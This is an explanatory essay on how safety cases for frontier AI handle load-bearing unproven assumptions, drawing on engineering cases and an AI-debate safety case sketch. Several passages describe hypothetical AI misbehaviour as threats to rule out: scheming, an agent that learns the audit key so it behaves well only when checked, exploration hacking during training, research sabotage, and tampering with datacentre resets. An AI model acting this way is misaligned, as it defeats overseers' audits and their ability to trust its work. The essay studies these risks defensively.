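# How safety arguments should handle load-bearing unproven assumptions

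## Safety cases, conjectures and conditional guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal ones in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since about 2024, researchers and a few companies have been trying to write safety cases for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

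Many of these arguments support their conclusions only if some unproven assumption is true. The assumption may be a mathematical statement that experts believe, or a belief about how one particular model behaves. It is load-bearing if the conclusion would lose most of its support were the assumption false. Cryptographers have faced the same difficulty for fifty years, since nearly all encryption in use depends on the unproven belief that certain computations are too hard for anyone to carry out.

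### The parts of a safety case

The basic unit of a safety case is the claim, a statement that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from the firm that developed the CAE notation, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is material a reader can check, such as a hardware reliability report, a set of test results, or a proof. An argument is an explanation of why that evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim above it. Context defines the terms and the setting. An assumption is a statement the case relies on but does not support.

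A published case shows how the parts fit. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and their account of it reduces to a small tree:

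- Claim: Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. (Context: internal deployment.)
  - Argument: this kind of harm takes two abilities together, and the model lacks at least one of them.
    - Claim A: to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a grasp of its own circumstances.
      - Evidence: published research and DeepMind's own threat modelling.
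    - Claim B: Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or lacks sufficient situational awareness.
      - Evidence: tests on proxy tasks that stand in for the real thing.

The step from A and B to the top is plain logic, so the doubt sits lower down. Claim A depends on a further premise: that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and hence that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal threat modelling behind this premise, only an intuitive analogy. They also found cases against it. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither took any stealth. (Knight Capital's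 loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as severe. CrowdStrike's, at an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, does not.)

Adelard lets authors leave out the argument between a claim and its evidence when it is obvious to the intended readers. Feakins and colleagues object to a frontier AI safety case that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The objection seems fair, because an assumption would have been visible in the missing argument.

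Engineers also use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses the same kind of tree but calls claims goals, arguments strategies and references to evidence solutions. GSN has a separate symbol for an assumption, an oval marked A, which SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". When authors attach an assumption to a goal, they assert the goal only where the assumption holds, and the same condition applies to all the argument beneath it. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument left undeveloped. CAE as Adelard presents it has no assumption symbol, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that authors may mark some claims as assumptions in Assurance 2.0, a newer method built on CAE. Putting an argument in either notation does not make it true, and SCSC warns readers of this in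 the case of GSN.

Writers on safety cases use "assumption" in different senses. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the first frameworks for AI, tells developers to "justify deployment assumptions", for instance that the model's weights are secure from human actors. SCSC instead uses the word for claims that are not given an argument of their own. Whether anyone has established a claim matters more to a decision-maker than whether it is called an assumption.

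### Conditional guarantees

A conditional guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property". Take an AI agent that does research for its developer. Suppose it could ruin a batch of work only by taking at least Z bad actions out of n, and suppose each action is bad with probability at most ε. The expected number of bad actions is then at most nε, and an elementary theorem, Markov's inequality, gives

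P(at least Z bad actions) ≤ nε / Z.

In an invented example, an agent takes a batch of 1,000 actions with an error rate of one in a thousand, and 50 bad actions are needed to do damage. The agent takes one bad action per batch on average, so the chance of a ruined batch is at most 1/50, or 2%. Anyone who accepts the two suppositions has to accept the 2%. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) ends its argument with a similar calculation. Its agent learns through debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer and a judge's verdict sets the reward.

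Stronger assumptions support stronger conclusions. If the bad actions are also independent of one another, like coin tosses, the chance of fifty or more in the same invented example drops from 2% to less than one in 10⁶⁰. The second figure deserves much less trust, because a system that was trying to do harm would bunch its bad actions together. Buhl and colleagues face a related problem, because their calculation fails if separate runs of the agent can coordinate. They propose resetting the datacentre between runs but concede that a system might interfere with the reset.

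### Three things people call assumptions

The developer could estimate the error rate by having auditors check a sample of the agent's actions. A pseudorandom generator (a program whose output looks random to anyone without its secret key) would pick the sample, so that the agent cannot tell which actions the auditors will check. The guarantee then rests on assumptions that would be true for different reasons.

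The claim that no feasible computation can predict the generator's output is a conjecture, a precise mathematical statement that people believe but have neither proved nor refuted. Its truth does not depend on the company or the model, and watching this agent behave well for a year would not settle it. A proof would settle it permanently. A feasible method of predicting the output would refute it and invalidate every safety case that relied on the generator.

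An empirical assumption is a factual claim about the particular system. The example relies on two: that the agent has no access to the secret key, and that it errs no more often on next month's tasks than on the ones the auditors sampled. Tests provide direct evidence about such claims, but the results become outdated when the model or its work changes. For example, Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth make an AI product more useful, so developers are working to increase capabilities that must be absent for Claim B to be true. They recommend that the safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

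A modelling assumption is an assumption that the formal object matches the real one. The theorem is about the number of bad actions. An agent might write a paper that misleads even though every sentence is technically true, which Buhl and colleagues list among the weak points of their own argument. If a bad action means a false statement, the count for that paper would be zero, but the research would still be ruined. The Gemini case has a similar gap at its top level. Its reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. A test of the bare model is weak evidence about the equipped one.

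Modelling assumptions are probably the easiest to overlook, because authors seldom write them down as claims. A proof cannot expose them, because it uses only the terms of the formal model. Tests may also miss them if the testers score results in the same terms. To find them, somebody has to compare the model with what happens in the building.

### Why nobody can simply ban unproven claims

If a regulator refused every safety case with an unproven premise, the same rule would exclude most of cryptography. The one-time pad would pass because it is provably unbreakable, but it needs a secret random key as long as all the messages it will ever protect, which makes it impractical for most purposes. Most other security proofs are reductions, which show that anyone who could break the system could also solve some problem that experts believe to be hard. No one has proved that these problems are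 hard. Doing so would generally also settle the central open question of theoretical computer science by proving that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve.

Theoretical guarantees for AI alignment also depend on unproven assumptions. The error bound that Buhl and colleagues want for their agent requires, among other things, evidence that the agent did not pass up rewarding strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced. They write that they do not know how to get robust evidence of this. Direct proofs about the network are unlikely to replace such claims. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, the mathematical verification of software, to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing doubts about their practicality for much simpler programs.

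A ban would also give authors a reason to leave out unproven assumptions they still depend on. GSN marks each assumption with an oval labelled A, which helps critics find the argument's weak points.

### Where frontier AI safety cases stand

Google has made the clearest commitment. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case for any model that reaches a "critical capability level", an ability that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. An internal governance body must then find the remaining risk acceptable before the model goes to outside users. For models that can greatly accelerate or automate AI research, the same review covers high-risk internal use, an extension Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025.

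Anthropic has moved towards a different document, the Risk Report. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a rule that required it to write an "affirmative case" for models past a certain threshold of ability in AI research, identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how it had mitigated them. Two weeks later it rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* around Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), effective from July, keeps the Risk Reports and has a section on external review. Although a risk report is an estimate of danger rather than an argument for safety, it can rest on the same unproven premise as a safety case. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues also counted OpenAI among the companies that had committed to something resembling a safety case.

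Other companies have made looser commitments. Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve that have published one. These policies set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and reduce those risks, which is a weaker commitment than promising to argue that a given system is safe.

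Most published safety cases are sketches. Feakins and colleagues list thirteen documents in the field. Two are company policies, five have "sketch", "template" or "example" in their titles, and most of the others discuss method. Buhl and colleagues say the argument in their own sketch is not strong with current techniques. The Gemini case is unusual because it is about a real model, but the reviewers could not establish whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy or was only exploratory research. More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that these documents mostly defend a finished system at release, whereas older industries develop the case alongside the system, from first design to decommissioning.

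Whoever decides whether to deploy a system will have, at best, a proof of "if A, then safe" in which A is unproven. If A is false, the proof doesn't show whether the system is safe. The chance of harm is at most the bound in the guarantee plus the chance that A is false. In the invented example above, the first term was 2%, and Markov's inequality doesn't bound the second. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment period. To meet that threshold with a conditional guarantee alone, a decision-maker would have to be at least 99.9% sure of A, even if the guarantee ruled out all harm whenever A held. Few people could honestly say they are that sure of an open conjecture, let alone of a claim about a new model's behaviour.

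## What makes an assumption load-bearing, and how to find it

Military planners faced this problem long before AI developers did. Between about 1989 and 1993, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, helped the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into one likely future, but this worked poorly once the Cold War ended. The researchers instead started with an existing plan and asked what the planners had taken for granted.

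### Load-bearing and vulnerable

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. It calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans, and vulnerable if some plausible event would make it fail within the period the plans cover. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaced "important" with "load-bearing". The book's running example is a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on the guest being free on Friday, whoever the guest is, but that assumption is shaky for a first date and fairly solid for a spouse's birthday.

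"Important" was a misleading word for load-bearing assumptions. The Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, as its plan assumed, but the plan would still hold if the Army fought alone, so that assumption carried little load. The plan also assumed, without saying so, that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. If they weren't, the plan was in serious trouble. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the plan, 15 stated and 8 unstated. They printed nine as examples and judged only the unstated ones among them even arguably important.

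The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan most depends.
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail, and how.
3. Choose signposts, events that would show an assumption weakening (a forecast of rain on Friday morning).
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold (getting an unreliable car repaired).
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure (arranging to borrow a neighbour's car).

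The last three steps concern monitoring and fallback plans, and they are only as good as the list of assumptions from the first two. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not stated. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. Dewar invented the method he is reporting on, and he and his colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

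In a safety case, a vulnerable assumption is one that might be false, now or later. This is broader than what the Army needed, because its assumptions were about the future and could become false. A safety case may also depend on a mathematical conjecture, which is already either true or false, and only our knowledge of it can change.

### Measuring the load

Probabilities give a way to measure how much load an assumption carries. Write C for the conclusion and A for the assumption. The importance of A is then

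I(A) = P(C given A) − P(C given not-A).

Reliability engineers use the same difference, called Birnbaum importance, to rank the parts of a machine. A part's Birnbaum importance is the probability that the machine works if the part works, minus the probability that the machine works if the part has failed.

In the earlier example, auditors check a secret sample of the research agent's actions. Suppose the developer adds a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. C is the claim that the agent does no serious damage this year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

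| Assumption | Credence | P(C) if true | P(C) if false | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's written reasoning reflects its real reasons | 60% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 2 points |
| The agent cannot read the key that selects the sample | 98% | 97.0% | 37.0% | 60 points |

Both rows give the same overall confidence in C, 95.8%. If the first assumption is false, the audits still catch most sabotage. If the agent can read the key, however, it can behave well whenever an auditor is looking and badly the rest of the time. A reviewer would probably still worry about the first assumption, because it is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

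Importance and credence can be combined. If p is the credence in A, then P(C) = p × P(C given A) + (1 − p) × P(C given not-A), and a little rearrangement gives

P(C given A) − P(C) = (1 − p) × I(A).

The left side is the confidence the developer would gain by becoming certain of A. On the right, 1 − p measures how vulnerable A is and I(A) measures how much load it carries. The gain is 0.8 percentage points for the monitor and 1.2 for the key, so the key deserves attention first, even though the developer is already 98% sure of it.

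The measure also gives an exact meaning to "most of its support" in the definition of load-bearing. Suppose a reader who had never seen the safety case would give C a probability of 30%. If the key is secret, the argument raises that to 97%, which is 67 points of support. The support falls by 60 points, or about 90%, if the key leaks, but by only about 3% if the monitor is useless.

The measure has two weaknesses. It requires an estimate of P(C given not-A), because a conditional guarantee doesn't supply that figure. It can also understate the importance of assumptions that back each other up. Suppose a system has two independent safeguards, each 90% likely to work, and either is enough to prevent harm. The importance of each is only 10 points, because if it fails, the other still works 90% of the time. If both fail, harm is certain. Negating assumptions one at a time would make both safeguards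 look unimportant, so it's worth negating them in pairs and larger groups as well.

### Ways of finding assumptions

The simplest way to test whether an assumption is load-bearing is to write it down, suppose it is false, and see whether the conclusion still has support. Identifying the assumption is harder. Dewar and colleagues advise looking at the choices in a plan. "We will stress offensive operations" reveals an assumption because it makes sense only if the world has certain features. A promise to train the best possible soldiers reveals much less, since no army would plan for bad ones. In a safety case, the decision to audit a sample of actions instead of all of them also reveals assumptions.

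Safeguards bring in assumptions of their own. Dewar describes a company that answers a competitor's threat by rebuilding its factories, which makes it depend on equipment deliveries and stable interest rates. Random audits likewise add the assumption that the audit key stays secret. Dewar also recommends showing outsiders the list of load-bearing assumptions, with the caveat that it includes only those the planners could think of. He says fresh readers find some of the most critical assumptions by adding something that seems obvious to them.

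American intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called a key assumptions check. They write out their current judgement and list every premise behind it, stated or unstated. They ask why each premise must be true and under what conditions it would fail, then keep only the premises the judgement needs. This differs from Dewar's method mainly in starting from a belief instead of a plan, which makes it the closer match for a safety case.

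A more systematic way to search for load-bearing assumptions is to check the argument link by link. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes writing two arguments. The safety argument explains how the designers have dealt with each hazard. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument, and it attaches to the links from smaller claims to a larger one, from a claim to its context, and from a claim to its evidence. For each link, the author has to give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explain why those gaps are tolerable.

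An imaginary insulin pump shows why some assumptions are harder to find than others. The argument is that the pump is safe because its designers have dealt with five hazards, from low blood sugar to allergic reactions. A reader who checks the link to the hazard list will immediately ask whether the list is complete. Further down, the argument divides insulin doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. A reader could go over that definition many times without noticing an assumption, because the two groups seem to cover every dose. But some pumps communicate by Bluetooth, and the definition may not make clear which group a dose triggered by an attacker belongs to. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the idea with a separate set of links to arguments about safety in operation.

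Filling in such a structure doesn't make anyone look for problems. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) argues that changing the process would improve safety cases more than new notations and tools would. Its method has authors look for ways the system may be unsafe, to counter confirmation bias.

A computer can find some of the assumptions in a mathematical proof. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq are programs that check every step of a proof, and a single command in them lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including any gap the author left open. The theorem's hypotheses appear in its statement. Together, the axioms and hypotheses form a complete list of what the proof assumes, which no method can produce for ordinary arguments.

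The inventory is complete only for assumptions inside the proof. It can't show whether the hypotheses are true of the real system, or whether the definitions mean what a reader thinks they mean. If the hypotheses contradict one another, the theorem is trivially true and worthless, but the list of axioms will still look normal. The inventory also doesn't cover the checking software or any code outside the proof.

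### Hidden assumptions in practice

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation and rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, traces that rating to Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the fault, act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume this. The NTSB gives no figure for "immediately", but ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that Indonesian investigators put the assumed time to diagnose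 the problem and react at four seconds.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser (the adjustable part of the tail) as MCAS would have, but it didn't simulate the sensor fault that triggered the movement. In the air, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air flight just before the first crash, on which a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

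The assumption about pilots was therefore written down, and anyone who negated it would have seen that the rating depended on it. But nobody had written down the condition that pilots would react just as fast with several other alarms going off. Boeing also had contrary evidence. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a test in which one of the company's pilots took about ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The NTSB's finding is about the safety assessment, and the agency stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. It recommended that manufacturers who assume a prompt response consider every alert that might accompany the failure.

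WPA2, the security protocol on most Wi-Fi networks for many years, had a better-hidden assumption. A laptop and a router first exchange four messages, called the handshake, to agree on a secret key. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, explain that the standard separates deriving a key from installing it. Once a device installs the key it has derived, it can encrypt messages with that key, numbering them from zero. It must never use the same number twice with the same key.

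When the router's second message (the third of the four) arrives, the laptop installs the key and then sends a confirmation. If an attacker blocks the confirmation, the router sends its message again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and restarts its numbering from zero. Because the numbers repeat, the attacker can decrypt messages.

Researchers published proof sketches of the handshake's security in 2005. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, presented an attack that contradicted nothing anyone had proved. The key stayed secret throughout, consistent with the earlier work, but the model behind that work didn't cover when a device installs its key. Negating the proof's premises could not have revealed the assumption "a device installs each key only once", because it wasn't one of those premises and the model couldn't express it.

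Vanhoef and Piessens suggested a fix, the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the pair published new attacks that got round both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to exhibit the attacks. It includes the resending of lost messages and a power-saving sleep mode that looks irrelevant to security. They also dropped the usual assumption of perfect encryption, so that an attacker in the model could exploit a repeated number. They proved that certain countermeasures are sufficient in this model. The model is much better, but anyone checking it for another omission has to go through a standard of more than three thousand pages and check whether the model contains each mechanism.

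In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such omissions in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs of correctness. They read the code and specifications, fed the programs corrupted files and unreliable network traffic, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They searched for more than eight months, specifically including the protocols central to the proofs, and found 16 bugs.

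| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected one read from the network to return a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Specification | 2 | The specification omitted a property that users would expect, so a server without it still passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, a build tool reported that the software had passed |
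| The verified protocols | 0 | None |

Nine of the eleven interface bugs could make a server crash or hang. Chapar shows most clearly that listing a proof's hypotheses doesn't establish whether they are true. Its proof required a reliable network, and its developers replied, correctly, that the guarantee holds if that condition does. But the servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. The condition was visible in the theorem, but someone would have had to read the interface code to see that it was false.

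The zero in the last row is also evidence in favour of proof. The team found 12 bugs in the corresponding protocols of four widely used systems without such proofs, using a year of bug reports. They warn against comparing total counts, since those systems are far larger and have many more users. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also a small sample.

For specifications, the team built a tool that could be adapted to other arguments. It disables random pieces of a working program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification doesn't cover the behavior that was disabled. In IronFleet, a seven-line change disabled the protection against executing the same request twice, and the verifier accepted the result. The developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee that protection, but a user who had assumed it was guaranteed would still be mistaken.

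### When to stop looking

One objection is that this search never ends, because every confidence argument has premises that also need support. In the insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues even ask whether the word processor might have corrupted the design document. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can't know when they have found every assumption, but say that 2,000 would clearly be too many.

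Hawkins and colleagues argue that safety cases ramble partly because the only test for including something is "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" They would limit the safety argument to claims that lie on the causal path to a hazard. Doubts would go into the confidence argument, where the effort spent on each should match its risk, which depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much that would damage the main argument. By this rule, the safety case for a pump need not address the possibility that a word processor fault introduced an error into a document, because nobody has reported such a fault and tests of the finished pump would reveal the error anyway.

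RAND has a stricter rule for dropping assumptions. Planners should first remove those that could not plausibly fail within the planning period, and shorten the list further only in extreme circumstances. Any further cut needs the agreement of the organisation's leaders, because it takes options away from them. Bloomfield and Rushby set the most demanding standard. Their method, Assurance 2.0, aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the conclusion.

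A workable rule for a safety case is to stop investigating an assumption when no answer could change the decision, which is close to Dewar's original definition of importance. Suppose the developer will deploy the research agent if confidence is at least 90%, another invented figure. Confidence stays above 94% whether or not the agent's written reasoning can be trusted, so the developer can leave that question open. If the agent can read the audit key, confidence falls to 37%, so the developer should keep checking that assumption. The rule also needs a limit on the total confidence lost to open assumptions, because fifty separate assumptions that each lower confidence by 0.8 points, as the monitor's does, could together lower it by 30 or 40.

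All these rules have the weakness that the people who judge which doubts are small usually wrote the argument. Boeing's assumption about pilots would have seemed low-risk to anyone who trusted the FAA's guidance. And no rule can rank an assumption that nobody has listed, such as the one about installing Wi-Fi keys, so the probability given to the conclusion has to include some allowance for unlisted assumptions.

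All 16 bugs found in the Fonseca study were in the specifications, the interface code and the auxiliary tools, which typically total only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what the proofs require people to trust. The team concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Even so, a reviewer with one week would probably do better to examine where the proof meets the rest of the system than to check the proof again.

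## What a safety case based on AI debate assumes

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a safety case sketch that relies mainly on theory about training. Earlier sketches for frontier AI relied on test results. Buhl and colleagues wrote the new one partly to find out which parts of such an argument are still missing.

The system is a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. Researchers send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent sends back a paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The only danger the sketch covers in detail is that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking data. Malicious code and escape from the datacentre would need separate but similar arguments.

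People can't efficiently check work like this, so the company trains the model by debate. The two debaters narrow their dispute, one sub-question at a time, until a judge can settle what is left. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement.

### The four claims

The conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
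2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong at most a fraction ε′ of the time.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not drift above a somewhat higher level, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Claim 1 can be false even when training looks finished. Rewards level off at an equilibrium, but they also level off if the debaters get stuck on a mediocre strategy or deliberately avoid a good one. Researchers call deliberate avoidance "exploration hacking" and the evidence needed to rule it out "exploration guarantees". One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust guarantees a major gap. They also say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, and they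 leave the evidence box for that claim blank. Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* that language models trained on one debate game did not behave as the game's theory predicts.

The sketch supports Claim 2 indirectly, because nobody has an answer key to compare the agent's answers with. It describes a hypothetical computation, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and calls a judge at the end of every branch. M would take far too much computation to run. The case has to show that debate gives the same answers as M, or as a slightly perturbed version of M, and that those answers are mostly true. The first part has to be proved mathematically. The second depends on whether the judges make systematic errors and whether exhaustive argument leads to the truth.

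For claim 3, the company counters drift by continuing to train the agent after release. Debates evaluate every action, and the company updates the model every k steps. This maintains the pressure towards honesty, but it could also weaken claim 4 by making the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to sabotage a project.

Claim 4 assumes that the stakes are low. The definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: a setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most

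O(ρk√T).

Here ρ is the most value that any single decision can lose, k is the number of steps between updates, T is the total number of steps, and O(...) means "up to a constant multiple". The average loss per step shrinks over time, because √T grows more slowly than T. But debate is not a perfect objective, so Buhl and colleagues suggest a second version:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The new term represents the errors that training never removes, and it grows in proportion to time. Suppose a decision can lose at most 1 unit, the company updates the model every 10 steps, ε′ is 1%, and the hidden constant is 1 (all invented figures). After 10,000 steps, the term for the delay in retraining is 1,000 units and the term for permanent errors is 100. They are equal at a million steps, and after 100 million the permanent-error term is ten times larger. More frequent updates reduce only the retraining term.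 If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous and both terms are too large to be reassuring.

### Obfuscated arguments

Early theory about debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

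Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no one has a known way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater says the number is prime and gives this argument:

- It has no prime factor below some number X.
- It has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which to attack. If it could, it could keep choosing the correct half of the remaining range and factor the number after about a thousand choices. If it guesses each time instead, it will almost certainly end up examining a range that contains no factor.

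The honest debater also has an argument, a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that some step of that proof must be wrong, though it can't identify which one. A judge who samples a single step will find it correct if it comes from the honest proof, and almost always if it comes from the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. They were more worried about the physics debates, where a dishonest debater can repeatedly choose a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater soon has many plausible claims, some of them false, and doesn't know which. Honest arguments can look much the same. Two honest argument trees had about 30 nodes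 each with less than half the tree written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single node to favour the honest side.

They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a more or less random search would expose its flaws. Such an argument would have to be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contained many errors. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified this way.

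### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a game in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, makes an argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Each round works as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
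3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether the number is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round.

The judge checks whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier ones. If they don't, the prover receives a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the error or a penalty for predicting it wrongly. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim directly. Rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so an honest prover that finally catches the estimator lying gains more than it has lost in all earlier rounds.

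The prover gains very little from obfuscation in this game. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The general proof shows that the estimator has a strategy whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. It doesn't show how to find that strategy, because the construction uses the true answers at every step. Training has to find it, so the argument again depends on claim 1.

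The protocol also needs a condition called stability. Let F(p) be the probability that the main claim comes out true when the subclaims have probabilities p = (p₁, ..., p_q). The breakdown is stable if, for every other set of probabilities p′,

|F(p) − F(p′)| < sδ whenever |pᵢ − p′ᵢ| < δ for every i.

Small errors about the subclaims must cause even smaller errors about the main claim. The theorem uses s = ½. Suppose 21 subclaims are all true, and we add an independent 1% doubt to each. If the main claim needs all of them, its probability falls by 19 percentage points, which is far too much for the argument to pass. If it needs only a majority, its probability falls by less than one part in a trillion, so the argument passes.

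The theorem has two conditions, which must hold for nearly all questions: the honest prover has a stable breakdown, and it can answer correctly every subclaim that comes up. In every approximate equilibrium of the game, then,

P(the prover's answer is correct) > 1 − 4δ.

In the Stackelberg equilibrium used here, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator makes its best response. The proof shows that an honest prover can guarantee itself a reward of roughly 1/n, where n is the length of the question, while the estimator can limit a prover that is right a fraction c of the time to roughly c/n. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than it could by being honest, which would not happen at an equilibrium.

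In the safety case, 4δ would play the part of ε′. If δ were 1%, the error rate could be as high as 4%. For the hypothetical research agent from earlier, which takes 1,000 actions and needs 50 bad ones to do damage, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of damage would then be 80% instead of 2%. A smaller δ would lower that limit but raise the bound on the estimator's computation. The theorem is asymptotic. It describes how computation grows with the length of the question and treats q, the number of subclaims per round, as a constant. But the bound contains a factor of 2 to the power 2q, and q grows at least in proportion to 8/δ. Ignoring constants, a δ of 1% means about 800 subclaims and a factor of 2¹⁶⁰⁰. A real estimator might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

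### What happens when an argument is unstable

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The half of the proof that limits a lying prover's reward does not assume stability. If the prover has no stable argument for the truth, neither honesty nor lying gets it a high reward. Its average reward then falls below a known threshold, so the developer can tell that training has not succeeded. Buhl and colleagues say more simply that the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question.

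Beth Barnes, who had described the original problem with Christiano, praised the theorem in a comment on the post but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She pointed out that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is always safe. The difficulty is telling which of those arguments are honest, and she did not think the new protocol did this for the 2020 examples. Requiring stability also rules out every argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

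How much is lost depends on how many useful questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. The safety case leaves the evidence box on stability blank, as it does the one for exploration hacking.

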